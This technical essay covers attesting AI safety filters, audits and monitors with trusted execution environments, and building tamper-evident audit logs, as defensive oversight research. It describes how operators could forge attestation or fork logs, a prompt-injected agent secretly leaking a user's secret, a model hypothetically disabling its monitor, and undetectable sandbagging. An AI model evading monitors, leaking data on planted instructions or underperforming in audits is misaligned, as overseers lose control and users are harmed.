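Most of the proposed defences try to establish that a machine is somewhere an attacker can't reach. This works well against outsiders, but an overseer may suspect the company that owns the building, which can reach the machine.

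**Memory integrity modes** are the only defence of these that is built into the processor. Intel recommends TDX's optional checksum mode against attacks like Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues say the mode would also stop DDRop from tampering with other customers' guests. But it doesn't stop an attacker from forging the measurement of a guest they started themselves, because that guest and its control data use the same encryption key.

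The stronger mode is therefore more useful to a tenant, who worries about someone breaking into their guest, than to an auditor. An operator trying to fool an auditor can leave the approved guest alone, start another with no filter, and give it the approved measurement. The mode doesn't prevent this if the operator owns the site.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence about where a guest is running by combining the processor's attestation report with a second report from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. Both reports record measurements of the guest as it starts. The verifier checks that these match and that the provider's certificate is genuine, so an attacker can't easily combine a report from a machine at home with one from the provider's data centre. The researchers tested the design on Google Cloud machines with TDX. It doesn't yet work with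 SEV-SNP, which measures a guest at launch but lacks TDX's registers for recording what the guest loads later.

Proof of Cloud assumes that the cloud provider is a disinterested third party. Its designers argue that a provider caught tampering with its own machines would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain. The assumption is reasonable when the suspect is a deployer who rents machines. An auditor who trusts the provider could then check that the deployer hasn't moved the model to a private server room with an interposer attached. If the provider itself is the suspect, the auditor has to rely on certificates that the suspect issued. The argument from reputation is also weaker if a government has ordered the tampering and can keep it secret.

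With **TEE Anchor**, an organisation signs a certificate for each processor it owns, containing that processor's unique identifier. A verifier then checks that the identifier in the attestation report matches the one in the certificate. A key stolen from a chip the organisation doesn't own fails this check, because the vendor's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. The check adds about 5 milliseconds, whereas the TPM reports in Proof of Cloud take 300 to 550 milliseconds. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD.

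Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements are a similar scheme for its own processors. AMD's provider-specific signing keys also show which cloud a report came from, but AMD intends them only for cloud providers. *TEE Anchor* works across vendors and is open to any organisation. The organisation remains responsible for securing its own sites and guarding against tampering in the supply chain, so the scheme doesn't help when that organisation is the suspect.

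An inspectorate could instead sign the certificates after examining each machine, and withdraw approval if an operator refused an inspection. The certificates would stop the operator from substituting processors from elsewhere, but the operator could still attach an interposer to an approved machine after the inspectors left.

**Guarded sites** address that problem if the overseer controls the guards. Management can order the company's own cameras switched off, so the overseer needs its own seals, cameras or on-site staff. It also has to be there early, because De Meulemeester and colleagues list tampering during delivery as one way to install their device, along with data-centre insiders and access compelled by law enforcement.

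Occasional inspections are much weaker than continuous guarding. An inspector who opens a server might spot an interposer, though a modified memory module would be harder to recognise. But TEE.fail's equipment has to be present only until it captures the attestation key, so the operator could remove it before an inspection and still use the key to forge reports. Protection therefore has to start before the machine enters service, or the machine needs new keys when protection begins. *TEE Anchor* suggests resetting a platform's attestation data at deployment, which Intel's SGX allows.

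Of the four, only guarding plausibly helps against an operator who owns the site. It is also the most expensive and intrusive, since the overseer has to keep people or equipment in someone else's data centre.

### The argument from repeated breaks

A sceptic could look at this record and conclude that TEEs are useless for oversight. The argument has four premises:

1. Researchers keep breaking TEEs, and will probably continue to do so.
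2. An operator under oversight could use these attacks.
3. The overseer wouldn't notice.
4. A protection that the operator can defeat unnoticed is worthless for oversight.

The record supports the first premise. Seven of the software attacks on SEV-SNP became public in about 13 months, and fixing Fabricked didn't prevent Mior. The attacks exploit more than one part of AMD's system. Several concern the Secure Processor's access to memory, which may be a badly designed part whose flaws researchers are gradually exhausting, but StackWarp and Skyfall exploit the main cores. The physical attacks depend on a design choice that neither vendor can reverse on existing chips.

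All the software attacks described here target AMD, which is only weak evidence that Intel's TDX is safer. Staleus does not apply to TDX, because Intel doesn't rely on a separate security processor. But Schlüter and colleagues considered studying Intel's equivalent of Infinity Fabric and soon gave up, because Intel's checks are proprietary and undocumented. AMD's greater openness probably partly explains why more attacks on it have been published.

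The second premise depends on who the operator is. A company that owns its servers has every kind of access in both tables, and much of the expertise is available free. Shen and Qin have published a complete version of their attack, and the DDRop team has released its circuit designs and software. A single support engineer at a large cloud provider is in a much weaker position because replacing a server's boot firmware or opening its case usually involves other people.

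Patches also weaken the premise, at least for software attacks. If the verifier rejects unpatched firmware, an operator can't use an attack that the vendor has already fixed, except on Milan, and would need a flaw that is still unpatched. Governments and large technology companies might well find one, but a smaller company would probably have to wait for researchers to publish one and then attack before the verifier raised its minimum firmware version.

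The third premise is partly true. The attestation report looks normal after a Fabricked or DDRop attack. Using stolen keys on a large scale is riskier, because every report signed with a key from one Intel processor carries that processor's identity. An overseer that knows which processors are in the building might notice one of them apparently running fifty guests on fifty machines. The operator could avoid this by stealing a key from every machine, but that would take longer and involve more people. A technician who has fitted unexplained circuit boards to a rack of servers may eventually tell a journalist or a regulator.

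None of this reliably detects tampering. A cautious operator who tampers with a few machines could well go unnoticed, especially if the overseer never visits.

The argument fails at its fourth premise. In the running case without a TEE, an administrator could disable the filter by editing one number in a settings file. With a TEE and a strict verifier, the same administrator needs an unpatched flaw or access to the hardware. That excludes many of the people who might otherwise disable the filter, including most intruders and dishonest employees. ANSSI advises turning confidential computing on for much the same reason.

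A TEE can make oversight worse if people trust it too much. For example, an inspectorate that cancelled its site visits because every server passed attestation would give up a check that the operator found hard to evade and rely on one that a $159 device can defeat. A valid attestation report is useful evidence when the operator lacks the means or the motive to forge it, but when the operator owns the site, the overseer needs other evidence that the report is genuine.

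The harm from a break also depends on what the TEE was protecting. If an operator disables a filter for a week and the developer finds out, the developer can stop supplying the model, which may limit the harm. But the developer can't recover the model's weights once a customer running it on its own premises has extracted them. It would therefore be reasonable to rely on a TEE to protect a filter on a customer's servers while refusing to send that customer a model whose theft would be a disaster.

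## Running safety checks and audits inside a protected environment

Suppose the TEE works as intended, and the developer in the running case puts the filter, monitor and model together in one attested guest. An auditor who receives a valid attestation report knows which code the guest started with. Whether the model is safely filtered depends on four separate claims:

- **The check ran.** The filter scored this prompt and this answer.
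- **The check is any good.** It gives dangerous requests high scores and harmless ones low scores.
- **All traffic passed through the check.** Users have no other route to the model.
- **The system obeyed the verdict.** When a score exceeded 0.8, the user got no answer.

### What attestation can support

A guest's measurement identifies the programs it loaded, but Gloria Z points out that a loaded program may never run. For example, a guest could contain the approved filter and never call it. To support a claim that the filter is in use, the auditor also has to read the code that connects it to the model and check that every request goes through it.

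The same reading can support the third and fourth claims inside the guest. The auditor can check that the inference engine accepts requests only from the filter, and that the program discards any answer whose score exceeds the threshold. Neither check covers what happens outside the guest, where the operator might run a second, unreported guest with no filter. If the filter only labels an answer "blocked" and relies on a web server on the host to withhold it, the operator could set that server to deliver the answer, so the guest should withhold it itself.

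Attestation is weakest as evidence that the check works well. It can show that the filter in use is identical to one somebody has tested, so the test results apply to it, but those results may be poor.

Even a carefully designed check can't be right about every program. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) models a guardrail as a machine that decides whether to let another program run. The guardrail is *sound* if it blocks every dangerous program and *complete* if it blocks only dangerous ones. The paper proves that no algorithm can be both when danger depends on what a program does. For example, a program could run a calculation and delete the user's files only if the calculation ends. A perfect guardrail would have to determine whether any given calculation ends, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. A finite blacklist also fails, because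 there are infinitely many dangerous programs.

Many useful guardrails are still possible within this limit. A guardrail that blocks every program is sound, since it misses no dangerous ones, and a practical one can block some harmless programs in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. Current filters fall well short of the theoretical limit because they misclassify text.

### Proving that a filter handled an answer

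Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out to support the first claim for people who use someone else's AI agent online. The agent's developer says that it runs behind a well-known open-source guardrail, but may have skipped or weakened the guardrail. The developer also wants to keep the agent's instructions secret, so users can't simply inspect everything. The system works as follows:

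1. A wrapper program containing the guardrail and its settings starts inside a TEE, which measures it.
2. The wrapper loads the developer's private agent. The measurement doesn't cover the agent, but the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls all go through the wrapper.
3. A user sends a message *x*, and the guarded agent produces a response *r*. The wrapper requests a signed report containing its own measurement and a commitment *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*).
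4. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with one computed from the published source code, and hashes their own copies of *x* and *r* to see whether the result equals *d*.

The commitment connects the measured code to one answer. Without it, the report would show only that a guarded agent existed somewhere. The developer can still run an unguarded agent alongside the guarded one, so users have to reject any answer without a proof.

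Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run many kinds of tools, inside Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. To simulate tampering, they changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the report in 100, and the response in 100. Verification failed every time, as it should have. These tests confirm that the hashes and signatures work, but they don't include attacks on the TEE or attempts to get around the guardrail.

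Running in the enclave made responses and guardrail checks 25 to 38% slower. For example, the average safety check took 547 milliseconds instead of 421. Each report took about another 100 milliseconds to produce and 5 milliseconds for the user to verify. The enclave needs a larger machine because it has to hold the guardrail's whole software environment in memory. That machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary one, or about $140 instead of $8 for a month of continuous use.

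The guardrail was much less reliable than the proof that it had run. It was Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. On a set of real chatbot conversations, it caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. Its F1 score, which combines these two kinds of error into one number from 0 to 1 (higher is better), was 0.56. Nearly half of the unsafe messages would have gone through, each with a valid proof that the check had run.

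The results could be worse than that average if the developer is malicious, because the guardrail is public and the developer can test harmful answers against a copy until some pass. Jin and colleagues describe a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting genuine proofs, and they warn developers not to advertise a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety.

The unmeasured agent might also attack the wrapper from inside the enclave. If it can run arbitrary commands there, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. The researchers suggest accepting only prompts and other non-executable material from the developer, which would significantly restrict developers who want to add their own code.

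The demonstration on the messaging app Telegram supports a weaker claim than the full design. The agent produces a proof only if the user asks or the agent decides to offer one, and the commitment doesn't include the user's message. A developer could therefore present "Yes, that's safe" with a valid proof even if the agent had been answering a different question. The language model also writes out its response again when it requests the proof. In the paper's example conversation, the response shown to the user and the one in the report are worded differently, so their hashes wouldn't match. This could be a slip in preparing the example, but it shows why users' software should check every hash automatically.

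### Whom the proof binds

Jin and colleagues trust Amazon's hypervisor to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. Because Nitro Enclaves are a provider-rooted TEE, their proof protects against a dishonest agent developer but not a dishonest cloud operator. In the running case, the operator is the suspect. An administrator who controls the hypervisor could run a wrapper with no guardrail and obtain a report for the approved wrapper.

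Much of the work happens outside the enclave. The wrapper sends text to Llama Guard through OpenRouter, an outside service, and the agent uses GPT-5.1 through another. The attestation report shows that the wrapper's code sends the text out and acts on the reply, but it would be the same even if OpenRouter answered "safe" every time. The wrapper can require a particular security certificate for each service, which confirms which service replied but not which model it ran.

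The general design doesn't depend on Amazon. A developer who distrusts the operator could run the wrapper in a confidential virtual machine based on AMD's or Intel's keys, and keep the filter's model inside it. That setup would need more memory and probably a confidential GPU, so the published costs are a poor guide to it.

### Certifying an audit

A developer could support the second claim by having someone test the model and then proving that users are getting the tested version. But the developer doesn't want to hand over the weights, and the auditor doesn't want to hand over the questions, because the developer could then train the model to pass. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a TEE to run the test without either party seeing the other's material.

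The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and data. The developer and the auditor each verify the TEE's attestation, then send the TEE their encrypted files. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox so that neither the model's code nor the auditor's can interfere with the measurements. It releases only an overall score, then publishes an attestation that links the score to the hashes of the model, test code and data.

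Another TEE serves the model to users. It retrieves the published attestation, hashes the model it receives, and shuts down if this hash differs from the one in the attestation. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the model, prompt, answer and audit score. If an approved model gives a harmful answer, the user can take this statement to the regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

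In the printed pseudocode for the audit, the TEE signs the hashes of the model and the test but not the score, although the accompanying text includes the score. This is probably a slip, but a system built that way would let someone publish a better score beside a genuine signature. Gloria Z warns of another possible flaw, in which two models with different behaviour have the same hash because the scheme doesn't fix the order of the values or takes the hash too early in loading.

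Schnabl and colleagues tested a prototype with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, in Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves had no GPU and limited memory, so the researchers *quantised* the model, storing each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. They used 500 prompts from each of three standard tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summarising news) and ToxicChat (whether the model gives toxic replies). The table compares the enclave with an ordinary machine that has the same number of processor cores, and with a GPU running the unquantised model.

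| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Running in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the ratio at 21.7, but by their own prices that is the ratio for the ordinary processor without the enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU, since the enclave only slightly more than doubled the cost of the ordinary processor. They expect that a version with confidential GPUs, which they didn't build, could cost as little as five times as much as normal inference.

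A certified score may not fully describe the deployed model, because the scheme allows the developer to audit a quantised model and deploy the full one, with a separate attestation that the quantised model was derived from the full one. The quantised model scored noticeably lower on MMLU, so the two aren't interchangeable. Toxic replies were too rare to distinguish the versions, at 10 to 12 per 500 prompts across three levels of quantisation. An overseer would do better to require tests of the exact version deployed.

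Attestation can't detect a model that deliberately underperforms in an evaluation, because the TEE certifies whatever score the model gets. A test of the model alone also doesn't cover the tools, instructions and filter around it, so the developer could connect the audited model to new tools without affecting its certificate, unless the auditor included the whole system in the test.

As in Proof-of-Guardrail, everyone has to trust Amazon. The paper proposes repeating the audit on several vendors' TEEs, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. This makes the score harder to forge but a leak more likely, because breaking any one of the TEEs would expose the weights and the questions.

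### Enforcing rules on an agent's actions

An agent can do harm through its tools even if its text looks harmless, so an overseer may care more about controlling its actions than its text. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a platform that checks every request an agent makes to a tool or another agent. Unlike the two systems above, Omega treats the cloud operator's hypervisor, storage and network as hostile. It relies on AMD's SEV-SNP and a confidential NVIDIA GPU, and does not aim to defend against physical attacks, side channels or stalling.

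Omega puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine and uses SEV-SNP's privilege levels to separate them from the software that controls them. A small security program runs at the top level. The orchestrator, which starts the agents and applies the rules, runs at the next level. The agents and models run below it and have no network connection of their own. To use a tool, an agent has to send a request to the orchestrator, which either forwards it or returns an error. This supports the third and fourth claims together, because the component that checks the request also controls the agents' only route to the outside.

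The rules can restrict which servers an agent contacts, which functions it calls, what values it passes to them, and how many times it calls them. They can also require the user's permission. For example, a rule might allow only one purchase per task, or stop an agent from adding a back door to a file that the user's computer runs at login.

An agent depends on components from several companies, and measuring all of them for every request would be slow. Omega takes 8.3 seconds to attest the platform, 15.6 seconds to measure the model and 1.6 seconds to measure the agent. It therefore stores these results and, for each new request, measures only the input, the user's rules and the output, which takes about 0.2 seconds. The final report combines the stored and new measurements with the user's nonce. Omega also records each action and each decision about the rules in a tamper-evident log, and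 returns the relevant entries with the result.

Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for verifying properties of protocols, to prove that under this scheme, if a user accepts the report, a genuine Omega instance computed the result. The proof assumes that the underlying hardware attestation works correctly, and the attacks on SEV-SNP cast doubt on that assumption.

The researchers inserted malicious instructions into the context of an agent based on the open model GPT OSS 120B to make it leak private data, repeat purchases, open forbidden files, use privileged tools or alter a payment. Without rules, 90% to 100% of attempts succeeded, depending on the attack. None succeeded when rules were in place, although stopping the altered payment depended on the user refusing permission.

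The researchers wrote both the attacks and the matching rules, and the tools were mock-ups. The results are good evidence that Omega enforces the rules it is given, but a developer would still have to think of the right rules. If the developer misspelled the name of the purchasing tool in the rule that counts purchases, the count would stay at zero and the limit would never apply.

Blocking an attack also doesn't get the user's task done. The agent made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts in normal use and for 71% when the attacker's instructions were present. Switching on the rules raised the figure under attack only to 81%. A smaller model did much worse, with 76% in normal use, 18% under attack, and 27% under attack with the rules on. Developers may be tempted to loosen rules that interrupt so much work, so an overseer should check the current rules regularly.

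The slowdown was modest. Checking a rule took about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the time for an inference request. Each step of an agent's work took 7% longer on average than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter form of isolation. Using the confidential GPU reduced the model's output speed by less than 3%, which suggests that the high overhead of Schnabl and colleagues' audits is mostly avoidable for models that fit on one GPU.

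However, the prototype did not include the separation into privilege levels or the measured boot. The researchers estimated that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time, but the security of that separation remains untested. Their experiments covered agents misled by malicious text, but an agent that exploited a platform bug to attack the rule engine would be a much harder test.

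Users and agent developers write Omega's rules. An overseer who distrusts both would need to supply its own rules, or at least approve a fixed set and reject reports that contain different rules. The rules also govern only an agent's calls to a tool. If they allow an agent to send code to an outside server, Omega can record the request but can't control what the server does with the code.

### What an honest operator can no longer see

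A TEE excludes honest operators along with hostile ones. Cloud providers can normally scan their guests for malware from the hypervisor, a technique called *virtual machine introspection*. Its advantage is that an intruder who takes over a guest can't switch off the scanner.

Suppose the model in the running case uses its tools to take over the guest's kernel and disable the monitor. A scanner in the hypervisor might notice the altered kernel on an ordinary guest, but it can't read a confidential guest's memory, so the provider has only outside signs such as network traffic and processor load. The developer could restore much of the lost visibility by running a scanner at SEV-SNP's top privilege level, and an honest provider would let that scanner run.

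AI providers face a similar loss when they seal off their users' conversations. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a provider that can't see anything derived from a prompt has trouble monitoring for misuse and diagnosing failures.

Developers disagree about how much customer data they need to see. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic keeps data for 30 days from business customers who use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI offers some customers *zero data retention*, meaning it doesn't keep their prompts or answers after processing. But OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, while the existing checks for these customers judge each interaction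 separately. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives the example of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest a cyber attack. In the running case, the filter would pass ten such requests if each scored 0.3.

OpenAI's proposed Private Safety Processing looks for patterns across related interactions and sends the company a narrow signal about the type of activity, which OpenAI uses to decide whether to act. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI stores it with encryption keys that the customer controls. CDO Magazine reported that OpenAI told customers its staff have no copy of the keys and can't see the content, even after a warning. OpenAI makes an exception for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for manual review and reporting.

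This arrangement protects customers from OpenAI but gives them more control over the evidence used in safety reviews. A customer planning an attack could withhold the keys or delete earlier conversations, so the service should refuse new requests when the review can't read the earlier ones. If the review also ran on the customer's machines, the customer would be the potentially hostile operator, and OpenAI would need attestation to know that the review was genuine.

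### Monitoring without reading the conversations

Gloria Z argues that overseers can prevent misuse of AI services while keeping them private. A regulator could require every request to pass through access controls, a filter and an audit log inside the TEE, without collecting the conversations. Flagged conversations would go to a second private system, which would handle them under its own published rules. Users could prove they are old enough for a service without revealing their identity.

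The user would check the code to confirm that conversations don't leave the protected environment without a good reason, and the auditor would check the same code to confirm that none skip the filter. Gloria Z adds that an auditor could use this method to check that a government isn't using AI for surveillance. She thinks such a service could be easier to audit than an ordinary one. That seems right for a remote auditor, who has little more than the operator's word to rely on with an ordinary server.

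In the running example, the monitor could keep its full record of tool calls inside the guest and send the safety team only an account number and a category, such as "possible cyber attack". Users would still have reason to worry, because someone could change the monitor's code to send whole conversations through the same channel. Users could check the code's measurement, but few could judge whether the code sends out too much.

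Before anything derived from a user's data leaves the guest, Shiina and colleagues' system, CORDE, records the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can read. On a benchmark of agents that often call outside services, this logging made tasks 0.44% slower.

In a demonstration, a user gave an agent a secret, then asked about a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained hidden instructions, and the agent followed them, sending the secret to an outside address and telling the user only the opening hours. CORDE didn't prevent the leak, but the user found it in the log. A second agent inside the TEE then examined the conversation and reported the cause to the provider without revealing the secret or giving the provider access to the conversation.

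This openness is better for protecting privacy than for catching misuse. If the log shows users every safety signal about them, someone planning an attack can see what triggered the monitor and reword their requests until no more signals appear. A safety team would probably want to delay or hide some entries, but then users couldn't check what those signals contained. Shiina and colleagues also assume that the provider won't do anything suspicious that leaves a visible record, such as sending itself encrypted text that the user can't read. This relies on the provider's concern for its reputation, which, as with Proof of Cloud, works less well if a government has given the provider a secret order.

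An auditor who relies on a monitor inside a TEE still depends on the chip vendor and on a complete measurement. Because the monitor and the private conversations share the same protection, an operator who breaks it could both read the conversations and disable the monitor.

Auditing the software may also be too difficult. The programs that run large models are complicated and designed more for speed than for easy checking, and companies want to keep parts of them secret. Gloria Z thinks hiding the weights may do little harm, since they are only numbers in a calculation, but she is unsure whether an auditor who can't see everything could judge the rest. Developers could make auditing easier by putting the filter and monitor in small, separate programs that the model's software can't bypass, as Omega's design does.

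The most serious difficulty is that nobody sees the misuse that the monitor misses. On an ordinary service, staff can read a sample of the conversations that passed the filter, find the dangerous ones, and use them to improve it. Anthropic's 30-day retention leaves time for this review. With a sealed monitor, staff learn only about the cases it detects, and a filter like Llama Guard 3 would miss nearly half of the misuse. The developer can test the filter with invented attacks or ask customers to share their conversations, but people planning misuse are unlikely to share theirs.

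## Audit logs the operator cannot quietly change

A monitor inside a TEE still has to leave a record for people to read days or months later, and that record is stored on a disk the operator controls. Cryptography can't prevent the operator from overwriting the record, so designers aim for a *tamper-evident* log, in which a reader can detect the change.

Suppose the monitor in the running case has handled eight tool calls, and the operator wants to hide the third from the auditor. There are five ways to do it:

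- **Editing:** rewrite the third entry so that it describes a harmless call.
- **Deleting:** remove the third entry and close the gap.
- **Cutting off the end:** remove everything after the second entry, as if the log stopped there. Restoring an old copy of the disk has the same effect.
- **Showing different versions:** give the safety team all eight entries and the auditor a version without the third. Engineers call this a *split view* or a *fork*.
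- **Never recording:** let the tool call happen without writing an entry.

### Hash chains

In a *hash chain*, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. If *e*ᵢ is the *i*th entry, then

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Editing the third entry changes *h*₃ and every later hash up to *h*₈. Deleting an entry or swapping two also changes the later hashes. A reader who already knows the correct *h*₈ can recompute the chain and see that the result no longer matches.

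But the reader has to get *h*₈ from somewhere the operator can't change. Otherwise the operator can edit the third entry, recompute the six hashes from *h*₃ to *h*₈, and save a chain with no visible fault. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking AI agents' permissions on a separate machine, acknowledges that someone privileged enough to rewrite the whole log gets caught only if a reader compares it with a hash stored elsewhere. Such a stored hash is called a *checkpoint*.

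The end of the chain is also weak. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last entry, because no later hash covered it. An operator can likewise cut off the newest entries, and the rest will still form a valid chain. The test also made the chain look stronger than it would be against an operator, who would recompute the later hashes that the test left unchanged.

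### Erasing keys after each entry

If the monitor signs every entry with the same key, an intruder who steals the key on Friday can rewrite Monday's entries and sign them again. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described a cheap way to protect the entries that a machine wrote before the break-in:

1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key, *K*₁.
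2. The logging machine uses *K*₁ to compute a message authentication code for the first entry, and stores the code with the entry.
3. It computes the next key, *K*₂ = *H*(*K*₁), and erases *K*₁.
4. It repeats this for every entry.

An intruder who arrives after the eighth entry finds only *K*₉. The intruder can't feasibly run the hash backwards to get *K*₃, so they can't produce a valid code for an altered third entry. The trusted machine still has *K*₁, so it can derive all the later keys and check the whole log.

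The intruder can still delete entries from the end of the log. But if they delete entries three to eight, they can't write replacements because the keys for those entries have been erased, so the log has to end at the second entry. A reader might think the machine crashed, unless they know it kept running.

In an email that Travis H. (2006) quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote*, Kelsey added that such logs only work if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them. An operator who is hostile from the start can copy *K*₁ out of an ordinary guest's memory before the guest erases it, and later forge the entire log. Erasing keys therefore protects against people who break in later. It would also help inside a TEE, where the model in the running case couldn't rewrite Wednesday's entries if it took over the guest's kernel on Thursday.

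### Merkle trees

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that nobody trusts the logger. Auditors demand proof that a particular entry is still in the log and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. To keep these proofs short, the paper uses a form of Merkle tree, the structure SGX used to protect its memory.

With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

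```
                     R
            /                 \
        h1234                 h5678
       /     \               /     \
     h12     h34           h56     h78
    /  \    /  \          /  \    /  \
   h1  h2  h3  h4        h5  h6  h7  h8
```

Each value in the bottom row is the hash of one entry. Each value in the rows above is the hash of the two values directly below it, for example *h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂), so the root *R* depends on all eight entries.

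Suppose the auditor has *R* from a checkpoint and wants to confirm that the third entry is in the log. The operator sends the entry and three hashes, *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆₇₈. This is an *inclusion proof*. The auditor then:

1. hashes the entry to get *h*₃
2. computes *h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)
3. computes *h*₁₂₃₄ = *H*(*h*₁₂ ‖ *h*₃₄)
4. checks that *H*(*h*₁₂₃₄ ‖ *h*₅₆₇₈) equals *R*

If the operator has altered the entry, the final value won't match. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of eight entries needs three hashes, and a log of a million needs 20, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. With a plain hash chain, the auditor would have to process every later entry as well.

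A *consistency proof* connects two checkpoints. Suppose the auditor took one on Wednesday, when the log had six entries. Its root was

*R*₆ = *H*(*h*₁₂₃₄ ‖ *h*₅₆)

On Friday the log has eight entries, and the operator sends *h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈. The auditor checks that the first two produce Wednesday's root, and that all three produce Friday's:

*R*₈ = *H*(*h*₁₂₃₄ ‖ *H*(*h*₅₆ ‖ *h*₇₈))

If the operator edited or deleted the third entry on Thursday, *h*₁₂₃₄ changed, so no single value can satisfy both equations. The proof also reveals whether the operator cut off the end of the log, at least if the cut removed entries covered by Wednesday's checkpoint. The operator can still remove or rewrite anything added since the latest checkpoint undetected.

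The proofs require little computation or space. Crosby and Wallach's slides report more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits per second on 2009 hardware. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same idea to AI agents, cites a 3 KB proof for a log of 80 million events.

Merkle trees became widespread through Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. It lets a website's owner discover certificates that someone else obtained in its name. The logs cover billions of certificates, and most users never read them. Google expects only a small number of dedicated auditors to download an entire dataset for the checks that need it. An AI auditor looking for dangerous tool calls would also need the entire log, because an inclusion proof is useful only to someone who already has an entry to check.

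### Witnesses and split views

Consistency proofs don't stop an operator from keeping two logs. The operator can show the safety team a log that includes an embarrassing call and show the auditor one that omits it. Each log only grows, so each reader's consistency proofs succeed. *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated* calls this kind of fork unavoidable when readers depend on one log server. The safety team and the auditor would discover the fork if they compared roots over a channel the operator doesn't control.

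*Witnesses* make this comparison routine. A witness is a server run by an outside organisation that stores the last checkpoint it signed for each log. Before signing a new checkpoint, it requires a consistency proof between the two. Readers accept a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it.

Readers need to require signatures from more than half of the witnesses. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require two signatures. The operator can show one version of the log to two witnesses and another version to two others, and all four will sign in good faith. If readers require four signatures, the two versions need eight between them, so the operator would have to corrupt at least three of the five witnesses to get them to sign both.

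Witnesses see only hashes, so they don't learn what the tool calls contained. They also don't check whether the entries are true. For an overseer, the witnesses' independence from the operator and from each other matters most, since five witnesses on the same company's servers are little better than one.

A public blockchain can replace the witnesses. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder builds a Merkle tree for every 100 entries and posts its root, linked to the previous one, on a blockchain. In their tests, the recorder caught all ten forks with these blockchain checkpoints and none without them. They estimate the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

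An operator can still rewrite entries made since the last checkpoint. At one entry per second, posting a checkpoint every 100 entries leaves a gap of up to 100 seconds. Posting every 10 entries shortens the gap to 10 seconds but raises the cost on the cheaper network to about $23. The operator could also delay a posting on purpose, so someone has to watch for late ones.

A blockchain is useful mainly because parties in a dispute don't have to agree in advance on whom to trust. An inspectorate and an operator under a treaty could probably agree on witnesses beforehand, so they wouldn't need a blockchain. *NovaFabric* (2026) instead adds a signed time from an outside timestamp service to each agent session, and keeps a separate Merkle log for each customer. A timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain time, which limits later rewriting. But the service normally stamps any hash it receives,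 including the roots of two conflicting logs, so it doesn't replace a witness that checks consistency.

### Why a TEE doesn't stop rollback

A TEE protects the monitor's memory but not its disk, which the operator can still swap for an older copy. The guest's memory is lost when it shuts down, so after a restart the monitor has to check the disk to find where the log ended. If the operator attaches Monday's copy later in the week, the monitor continues from Monday's last entry, and the log shows no sign of the entries written since.

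Something outside the guest therefore has to record how many entries the log has. The simplest version is a counter that can only go up. If the counter is at eight and the disk holds five entries, the monitor does not start. A counter on the operator's own server helps only if the operator can't reset it or replace the part that contains it.

The monitor should also save each log entry before it raises the counter, and release the tool call only after both steps. If it raises the counter first and crashes before saving the entry, the restart will look like an attack even if the operator did nothing wrong. If it saves the entry first and then crashes, the log will be one entry ahead of the counter, which the monitor can accept. The operator could delete that extra entry undetected, but the monitor would not yet have released the tool call, so the entry would not correspond to anything the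 model did.

If the monitor relies on a single outside counter, the model can't work while that counter is down. A group of machines can do the job instead. Suppose five machines each store the number of entries and the latest root. The monitor treats an entry as saved once three of them have confirmed it, and after a restart it waits for replies from three. Any two groups of three share at least one machine, so at least one reply contains the newest value. Two research systems, ROTE (2017) and Nimble (2023), protect TEEs in broadly this way. The monitor also has to send a nonce with its request, or the operator could replay old replies.

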